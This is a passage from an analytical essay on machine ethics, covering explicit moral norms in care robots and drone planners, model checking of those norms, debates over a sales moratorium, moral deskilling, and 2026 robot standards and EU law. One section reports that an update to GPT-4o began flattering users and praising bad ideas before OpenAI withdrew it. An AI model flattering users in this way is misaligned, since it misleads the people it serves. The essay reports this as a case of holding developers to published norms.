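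Nothing attacks the argument for warning, and warning provides an attack on each of the other three. If someone asks why the robot didn't charge its battery, the answer is that preventing some harm to the patient mattered more than staying charged, even if it somewhat reduced her autonomy. Liao and colleagues also proved that the actions the arguments justify are always those that can rank first for the robot. The explanation therefore can't diverge from the choice, as it can when a language model explains itself.

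This much detail lets a critic find a fault in the robot's judgments by reading two tables. Clause 7 sets the minimum for autonomy at −4, the largest loss the scale allows, so once an action is a point better at preventing harm and meets the clause's other minimums, no loss of autonomy counts against it. None of the ten facts is about whether the patient is clear-headed. The robot would therefore treat a lucid woman who had thought carefully about her refusal exactly as it would treat a confused one, warning her and then notifying the overseer if she still refused. The Andersons' earlier rule treated the two women differently, and many people would think it a serious fault that the robot does not.

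The explanation gives the scores but not the reasons for them, so a reader may wonder why looking for another task counts as doing the patient some good. Liao and colleagues also say they have not yet represented the link between the principle and the cases that produced it. Someone who asks why clause 7 gives autonomy so little weight therefore can't trace the clause back to a case and dispute the ethicists' verdict.

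### Proving that a robot follows its norms

Tracing one decision doesn't show that the robot will apply its norms properly next time. Engineers can test this with *model checking*, in which software works through every possible combination of inputs to a program to check that a stated property always holds. Louise Dennis gives a simple example in the 2021 talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. A robot must stop if it believes there is an obstacle and follow a path if it believes there is one. "Believes" means only that the program has stored the statement. The software checks all four combinations of obstacle and path.

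The proof shows that *if the robot believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop*. It doesn't cover cases where the robot's beliefs are false or its brakes don't work.

Dennis, Fisher and others applied the method to ETHAN, the system that ranks emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. To compare two plans, ETHAN sets aside the concerns that both violate and compares the worst remaining violation in each. If those are equally bad, it ranks the plan with more violations as worse. In one scenario, the aircraft turns left, damaging itself and airport equipment, rather than turn right and risk hitting people or carry on and risk hitting a manned aircraft.

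The researchers checked ETHAN in three ways:

- They left the plans unspecified and tried every combination of violated concerns. The aircraft always chose the least unethical plan.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. The aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.
- They varied whether the plans succeeded. The aircraft again always made the least unethical choice.

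With three plans and four concerns, the first check would cover 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. That would take a person weeks, but it is very little work for a computer.

These results are strong but narrow, because the proof assumes the labels on ETHAN's plans are correct. If the planner fails to detect that a field is full of children, ETHAN will choose the field and the proof will still hold. Dennis and Fisher add that the work assumes the aircraft's ordinary decisions are ethical by default because engineers have tested or verified them separately.

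A proof about the Bristol robot and the hole has a similar condition. Dennis reports that the human doesn't fall in if the robot can always find a safe path to her when it believes she is in danger. That condition may not hold when two proxies are in danger at once, so the proof gives little assurance in that case. The researchers also used a probabilistic method to calculate the chance of the human falling in, which is more useful to anyone deciding whether to walk near the robot.

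Even a perfect proof can't show that the norms are right. Dennis suggests that stakeholders could, in theory, approve the rules or numbers as a fair statement of their values, leaving engineers to prove that the machine applies them correctly. But her example of a smart home shows how values that seem reasonable can stop the home from evacuating its occupants. The home values people's safety at 10 and having to leave the house at −1. It also follows the principle of double effect, under which an action's good consequences must outweigh the bad and nobody may *intend* a bad one. In a daytime fire, getting everyone out scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the good outweighs the bad. But people become safe by leaving, so the home would have to intend that they leave, which the principle forbids because leaving counts as a bad consequence.

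Even if the occupants approved every number and the principle, and engineers proved that the home obeyed them all, the fault could go unnoticed until the roof collapsed. Dennis therefore recommends also checking "sanity" properties, such as safety concerns that override everything else, and particular scenarios where people already know the right answer. Once someone finds the fault, explicit norms make it easy to repair, because the designers can stop counting an evacuation as a harm.

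### Readable rules and unreadable perceptions

A readable rule is less helpful if the robot relies on an opaque network to decide when the rule applies. Malle and Scheutz describe a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people judge this intentional. If they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, it looks like an accident. A security robot might have the norm "report theft". Hardly anyone would dispute that norm, so almost the whole argument would be about whether she meant to take the shirt. If the robot used a network trained on shop videos to decide that, nobody could read the reasons for its decision.

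Defenders can reply that explicit norms at least let people see where the problem is. The woman could see from the robot's record that it judged the act intentional, and she could produce a witness to dispute that. Liao and colleagues go a little further by letting their robot reason about its perceptions. If its sensors indicate that its battery is both low and fully charged, and it also has information that the battery is faulty, it rejects "fully charged" and can explain why.

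This works well for batteries but less well for "she is clear-headed", which is partly a moral and legal judgment about how much understanding a person needs to refuse treatment. If designers leave that judgment to a network, they move much of the ethics out of the readable rule. They could instead write down the signs that count, such as whether she can name the drug and describe what might happen without it. People could then argue about the signs, though the robot would still have to interpret her answers.

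### Can people criticise a robot that has no norms?

People can also criticise a robot's behaviour without looking inside it. A hospital could write its own standard, for example that a doctor must hear of any dangerous refusal within two hours, and test the robot against it. If the robot missed the limit in 12 of 100 trials, the hospital could reject it or send it back for retraining. The norm would be explicit and open to dispute, but it would belong to the hospital, not the robot.

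This is a strong objection, and for robots with narrow jobs it may be decisive. The designers of the fixed reminder rule could publish a page explaining why they chose three refusals, and that would give the patient most of what they wanted to know. Dennis and Fisher themselves count reading the design documents as one way to understand a machine's ethics, along with getting an explanation from the robot afterwards and reconstructing its decision from a log.

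An audit is less useful for finding out *why* the robot missed those 12 cases. It may have misheard the patients, misjudged the danger or given too much weight to their wishes, and each mistake needs a different fix. Retraining might correct the 12 but introduce errors in cases the robot had handled well. With an explicit norm, engineers can change only what people objected to and then prove that the rest of the ranking still holds. This advantage grows with the number of situations a robot may meet, because no hospital can test them all.

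Hospitals should run the audit in any case and test whether editing the rule changes the robot's conduct, since a rule that looks sound may not be the one that determines what the robot does.

### Whose norms?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens thinks disagreement defeats the project before any of this matters. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins report his argument, it is roughly this:

1. To build a robot that reasons morally, someone must program it with an ethical theory.
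2. People will never universally agree on which theory to use.
3. So there is no point in trying to build one.

Premise 2 is surely true, but premise 1 is doubtful. The Andersons' program starts from cases rather than a theory, and only from cases where ethicists agree on what is at stake, how much, and which action is better. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both agree that a nurse should not ignore a confused patient's refusal of a life-saving drug. But ethicists often disagree about the cases people most want settled. The program can also leave a choice undecided, because Liao and colleagues treat neither action as ethically preferable when one clause favours the first and another favours the second. A well-designed robot would report such a tie to a person rather than pick an action without saying so.

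In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle gives a simpler answer to the question of whose norms a robot should learn. He says it should obviously learn the norms of its community, as a newborn baby should. He expects robots to have specific roles in limited settings, so a care robot would need to learn how to behave in a senior home but not in a kindergarten.

A senior home is a community, but its members may not agree about much. Residents may want to be left alone, their children may want to hear about every missed pill, and the staff may want fewer alarms. Communities can also have bad norms. A robot that learned from a home where everyone talked over the residents would talk over them too. Children also pick up such habits, but some later reject them.

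The better reply to Tonkens is that leaving out explicit norms doesn't avoid the disagreement. A robot that alerts the doctor at the third refusal already favors either the residents or their children, and so does one that never alerts anyone. In both cases, the designers have settled the matter without telling the people who disagree. If the rule is explicit, a residents' council can see that clause 7 gives its members' autonomy almost no weight, and can demand a change. People settle many other disagreements by making a rule that some of them dislike and keeping the means to change it.

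Explicit norms make public decisions possible, but this reply depends on somebody organising those decisions and letting the council make them. A manufacturer could still write the norms alone and ignore complaints, and Dennis lists identifying the stakeholders among the field's open questions.

### Trust in what?

Some machine ethicists also argue that robots with moral reasoning would increase public trust. The Andersons present machine ethics as a more realistic response to people's fears about AI than preventing the development of such machines.

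van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people may accept a technology that isn't acceptable, as they do when their phones track them. They also ask what exactly the public is supposed to trust:

- If it is the *algorithm*, someone must open it up, so that outsiders can examine how it works, which decisions went into it and what the alternatives were.
- If it is the *designer*, designers need a public code of conduct.
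- If it is the *process* of development, the public needs standards and certificates, as it has for Fairtrade goods.

None of this requires a robot to reason morally, so they are right that trust alone is a weak reason to build one that does. But their demand for openness supports the other side, because using norms that people can read and trace is one way to open an algorithm to inspection. The Andersons' care robot comes closer to meeting that demand than most robots do.

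Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think machine ethicists are inconsistent, because they want moral robots on the grounds that complex machines are unpredictable, yet ask the public to trust those same machines. They allow that we may trust unpredictable people, but ask how much unpredictability the public is supposed to accept in a machine. ETHAN suggests an answer. Nobody can predict which emergency an aircraft will meet, so nobody can predict what it will do, but engineers have proved that it will choose the least bad of the plans it receives, according to its ranking. A passenger could reasonably rely on that, at least if the plans were labelled accurately.

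Explanations can also lead people to trust a robot that doesn't deserve it. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that justification is the most effective type of explanation for changing users' attitudes to a system, and they see this as a reason to provide justifications. A company with a bad robot might provide them for the same reason, so patients are better off if someone independent can check the robot's justifications against its log.

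### Norms that AI companies publish

Some developers of language models now publish the norms they want their models to follow. OpenAI released its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. Both companies had mainly chatbots and software agents in mind, but these documents are the most prominent attempts so far to let the public read an AI system's norms.

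In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and praise terrible ideas. Because OpenAI had already published a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, critics could point out that the model was breaking its developer's own norm. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release, and suggested that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem.

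People could therefore identify the norm, and their objections changed what the model did. But they couldn't tell how the model had applied the norm, or whether it had applied it at all. Even OpenAI could only work out a likely cause in the model's training. Critics could hold the company to the text, much as they could hold the hospital to its two-hour limit, but the text was no evidence that the model followed it.

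Critics can also dispute the norms themselves. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. In August 2025 it reported that they mostly agreed with the document and that it had changed some passages where they disagreed. This is a modest version of the public decision-making that defenders of explicit norms have in mind, although OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make.

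Anthropic's 2026 constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do, but it mostly explains the company's reasons and leaves Claude to weigh them. Explained reasons give critics more to argue with than bare rules do. They also make a breach harder to establish, because a model that weighs ten considerations badly hasn't clearly violated any one of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not always fit the constitution's description.

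Published norms also help abusers. A relative who wants to deceive the medicine robot can read its rule and learn which lie will work. Tax law has the same weakness, but few people would want it kept secret. A hospital could compromise by publishing the rule but not the questions the robot uses to decide whether a patient is muddled. A patient the robot wrongly judged muddled then couldn't dispute the questions herself, and would need an inspector with access to them to do it for her.

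## Research, sale and a proposed moratorium

Even a robot whose norms people can read and correct may not be fit to sell. Calling such robots "worth attempting" could mean that researchers should study them in the laboratory, that a few hospitals should use them under supervision, or that companies should sell them to anyone who wants one. A person can consistently support the research and oppose the sale, as several people in this debate do.

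### Laboratory, ward and shop

Most of the objections get stronger as the robots spread:

| Objection | In a laboratory | In restricted use | On general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot behaves badly | Finding out how is the purpose | Serious, but staff can step in | Serious, and often nobody is watching |
| Someone reverses its norms | Little to gain | Affects a few machines | One attack could reach a whole fleet |
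| Users think it cares about them | Researchers can explain afterwards | Serious if patients are confused | Serious, and sellers may profit from it |
| People lose moral skills | No effect | Possible among staff who hand over decisions | The main worry |

Only a few objections apply to laboratory research. Ryan Tonkens suggested that the billions it would cost to develop moral machines might do more good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan reply that we don't ask other fields of research to prove that they are the best use of the money. That is fair, but a hospital choosing between a robot and two nurses should ask which is the better use of its money. It might also be wrong to create a machine that can suffer, even in a laboratory, but this objection applies to full ethical agents, not the explicit ones that researchers are building.

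Restricted use is harder to judge. Formosa and Ryan worry that children could form attachments to care robots that make it harder for them to bond with people, and that families could use a robot as an excuse to neglect a lonely relative. They worry less about office assistants and companions for adults who aren't vulnerable. But explicit norms seem most useful in care work, where robots tend to serve the people they could most easily harm. That is a good reason to start with a supervised ward rather than a private home.

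### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want policy makers to stop the sale of "robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills" until machine ethicists give a good reason for building them. Academics could go on studying the issues. The moratorium would protect buyers, other people who come into contact with the robots, and society at large.

Their main reasons are that moral reasoning seems to add nothing essential to how a robot works, and that the word "moral" misleads people about what the robot is. They also say the technology poses "an existential challenge" but don't explain what they mean.

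It isn't clear which robots the moratorium covers. Their conclusion is about robots *claiming* to reason ethically, but in their abstract they say that the development of commercially available artificial moral agents should go no further. If the moratorium covers claims, a company could sell the Andersons' medicine robot as long as it didn't call it ethical, but couldn't sell a toy with no norms at all as an "ethical robot". If it covers the ability to reason ethically, the medicine robot stays off the market whatever its maker calls it. A rule about claims would address their complaint about misleading language but not the loss of moral skills, which depends on what the robot does.

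The exemption for academics also fits the field less well than it did in 2018, because a company, Google DeepMind, has run some of the largest tests of robot constitutions. A ban on sales would still allow these tests, but companies would have less reason to pay for them.

### The case for allowing sales

A commentary published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2020 rejects the moratorium and offers a "presumptive" case for selling the robots, meaning one that holds unless someone produces a strong enough reason against it. The case goes roughly like this:

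1. A ban on making or selling something restricts people's freedom, so it needs a strong justification.
2. The dangers that van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe are either too uncertain to justify a ban or call for milder measures.
3. So the law should let companies sell artificial moral agents.

The freedom in step 1 belongs to both makers and buyers. The philosopher John Rawls counted free choice of occupation among the goods every citizen needs to pursue a good life, and building moral machines is an occupation. The commentary objects that protecting people from a product they have knowingly chosen is paternalistic, and that if sellers mislead buyers, there are remedies other than a ban.

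In support of step 2, the commentary points out that the dilemma of the drunk woman fleeing a violent partner could also arise with an ignition lock, and that this isn't obviously a reason to ban ignition locks. It also compares a misleadingly named robot to a self-help book. Some people probably stake their happiness on naïve advice from such books, and it isn't obvious that believing a safe machine is moral would harm them more.

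The ignition lock shows that a machine's potential to face moral dilemmas is not enough to justify banning it. The book is a weaker example because a book can't withhold a patient's heart drug or run anyone over.

That difference also shows the main weakness in the case, which is that the charge of paternalism only covers people who choose the robot for themselves. Pedestrians don't choose the cars that drive past them, and a resident of a care home may have no say in whether the home buys a robot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins explicitly want to protect people like these, and clearer labels wouldn't help such pedestrians and residents much.

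Step 3 is also compatible with quite strict regulation. Governments make drug companies test a drug before they sell it, and few people think this violates the freedom to choose an occupation. The commentary makes a good case against a blanket ban, but not against a regulator that approves each kind of robot for a particular use.

A ban on sales would also miss some of the most dangerous robots. According to the commentary, states could make and use military robots mostly outside the market.

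### Is it too early?

Alan Winfield defends research into moral robots as science. In his part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, he says he wants to know whether a computer can model moral behaviour and what machinery it would need. He is less concerned with whether such robots are useful, and he remains sceptical about using them in the real world, as he was in his 2018 post.

Nevertheless, he called the moratorium premature in 2019, because commercial development had "not started at all". This objection is weak, because a moratorium is least disruptive before anyone has built a factory or taken orders. It is even weaker now that a large company is developing general-purpose robots that reason about safety before they act.

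In practice, the two sides want similar things. If moral robots became practical, Winfield would want public consultation, then tougher testing before anyone certified them as safe, and finally more oversight than ordinary robots get. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would keep the robots off the market until somebody shows a good reason to build them, whereas Winfield's conditions are mostly about how to control them.

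Winfield also says that nobody can know whether moral robots would increase public trust without proper field trials. Those trials would take place outside the laboratory but needn't involve selling anything, so a sensible moratorium would allow them.

### What could building one teach us?

Some machine ethicists think the attempt is worthwhile even if nobody ever uses the robot. In 1994 James Gips hoped that programming ethical theories would reveal their assumptions, and that people would learn to behave more ethically as a result.

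Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason morally. Research in moral psychology suggests that emotion, our evolutionary past and irrelevant situational details influence people's judgments. On this view, someone who programs a robot to maximise happiness may learn a lot about utilitarianism but very little about people.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats a utilitarian robot as a model of the human mind. But Gips was talking about the theories themselves, and the Andersons also mainly hope to learn about ethics. They expect their method to uncover principles that ethicists follow but have never stated, and to expose inconsistencies that someone then has to resolve. In their care robot, for example, one clause gives autonomy a low weight, which would be much harder to notice in an ethicist's verdicts on separate cases.

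The Andersons also think it helps to ask how machines should treat us, because people who ask how to treat each other tend to favour themselves. They compare this to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will have in society. The comparison slightly overstates how impartial people would be, since a hospital manager choosing a robot's norms knows that she is not the patient.

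Erica Neely sees a different benefit. Any driver could face an unavoidable collision and have to choose what to hit, but most of us never think about it. Someone who has to program a car can't avoid the question so easily.

Winfield's interest is closer to psychology. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand." He uses his robots to test the theory that minds predict what will happen by simulating it. Because one robot dithered between two people in danger, he also concludes that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans. That conclusion goes too far, since the experiment tested one simple robot and no humans.

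These arguments support research on such robots, but not their sale. Christian Herzog, an engineer at the University of Lübeck, thinks early sales could even spoil the research. In *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* (2021), he argues that studying these machines poses no real threat, but that if crude versions spread, people may start to reason as the machines do. Scientists would then be studying a human morality that the machines had already narrowed.

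### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about *moral deskilling* is the best-known objection to wide use:

1. People acquire and keep moral skills, such as noticing distress or judging when to make an exception, by practising them.
2. If machines take over many moral decisions, people will practise less.
3. So people will become worse at making moral decisions.

Formosa and Ryan accept that people could lose moral skills by leaving decisions to machines. They compare this to the Luddites' correct fear that machines would replace their skill at weaving, and agree that losing moral skills would be more serious. But they point out that a single robot in a laboratory doesn't deskill anyone. The danger depends on which decisions people hand over and how often, and they recommend particular caution in care work. This is a good reply to calls to stop the research, but it concedes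 a lot to people worried about sales.

Other replies try to show that the danger is small. Adam Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has shown to be true. Neely says she doesn't hand all her arithmetic to a calculator, and that people won't hand all their moral decisions to machines. But people don't have to hand over all their moral decisions to get worse at making them. A nurse who no longer deals with patients' refusals could lose the skill of handling them while remaining an excellent friend and parent.

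Herzog thinks the comparison with calculators fails for another reason. Everyone agrees on the rules of arithmetic and can retrace a calculator's steps, but people disagree about morals, so they would find it much harder to notice a moral calculator's errors. He also expects people to use one mainly to save time, which would leave them little time to check it. He does cite evidence that pupils who received special instruction with calculators got better at mental arithmetic, so the technology itself need not be harmful.

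He also worries less about people losing their moral skills than about everyone's judgment becoming the same. He thinks this would happen if companies sold uniform products on a mass scale, people used them to save time, and the products crowded out conversations about everyday dilemmas. He admits the last condition is speculative. He suggests a moratorium until citizens, politicians and scientists have worked out regulations, though he fears that a standard requiring one moral framework would itself narrow people's thinking.

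The 2020 commentary replies that people are most likely to regard machines as better moral reasoners if the machines can state their reasoning, and that people would still have to examine and dispute that reasoning, just as they dispute what philosophy professors say. A residents' council arguing about a care robot's norms, for example, would get moral practice because of the robot.

The available evidence casts doubt on whether most people would examine the reasoning. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT advised participants on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced them whether or not it included an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that when an AI model gives reasons, people may come to see it as unbiased and "ethically literate", which may lead them to bypass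 their own moral experience.

These experiments show that a chatbot's advice influences people, not that it makes them lose skill. Someone who follows the advice today may be just as capable of judging alone tomorrow. There is little research on deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual and narrative work, along with one quasi-experimental classroom study that reported a modest effect. Researchers could test Vallor's prediction properly by giving half the wards in a hospital a robot that handles refusals, then testing all the nurses a year later on cases without it.

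The amount of practice that people lose also depends on what they want the machines to do. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered either an AI that checks whether others comply with moral norms or one that makes moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. If this carries over to robots, buyers may prefer one that questions a nurse's decision to one that makes the decision for her, and she would then keep most of her practice.

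### What standards and laws require in 2026

None of the main standards or the two main EU laws requires a robot to represent moral norms. They mostly regulate how people design robots and how safe those robots are.

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, was published in 2016 and has since been revised. Designers who follow it look for ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, much as they would look for sharp edges, and then reduce the risk. They can do this without giving the robot any norms.

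The IEEE, an international engineering association, has published a voluntary series of standards:

- **IEEE 7000** (2021) sets out a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value and turning those values into design requirements.
- **IEEE 7001** (2021) defines levels of transparency. Its higher levels for users involve a robot explaining what it has just done and answering what-if questions.
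- **IEEE 7007** (2021) provides a formal vocabulary for describing "ethically driven" robots.

IEEE 7007 comes closest to requiring explicit norms, but it only gives engineers a way to describe them. The transparency standard doesn't require them either. Winfield thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot, "why did you just do that?", but a robot could truthfully answer "because you refused three times" without having explicit norms.

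The EU's new Machinery Regulation covers many physical robots, though not ordinary road vehicles. It will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to a note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Under its safety rules, machines with some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Where relevant, they must also tell their operators what they are going to do and why, but the reasons don't have to be moral ones.

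The regulation is stricter about machines that learn. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the regulation's list of high-risk machinery includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, these need an independent assessment. A safety component with a fixed, written rule wouldn't need one on that ground, so the law gives manufacturers a slight incentive to prefer fixed rules to learned judgment.

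The EU's AI Act, which requires risk management, record keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, could have applied to robots alongside the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, gives the example of a machine with an AI device to prevent collisions. An amending regulation in 2026, known as the omnibus, has largely removed the overlap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide, explains that the amendment moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves regulation mainly to each sector's own law. The Machinery Regulation will therefore contain most of the AI safety rules for robots of this kind.

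Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further than any of these. Since 2021 it has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the car must endanger one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age. These are moral norms, and a legislature chose them in public. But the law doesn't require the car to represent them, so engineers can build in the required behaviour and leave the moral reasoning to the legislators.
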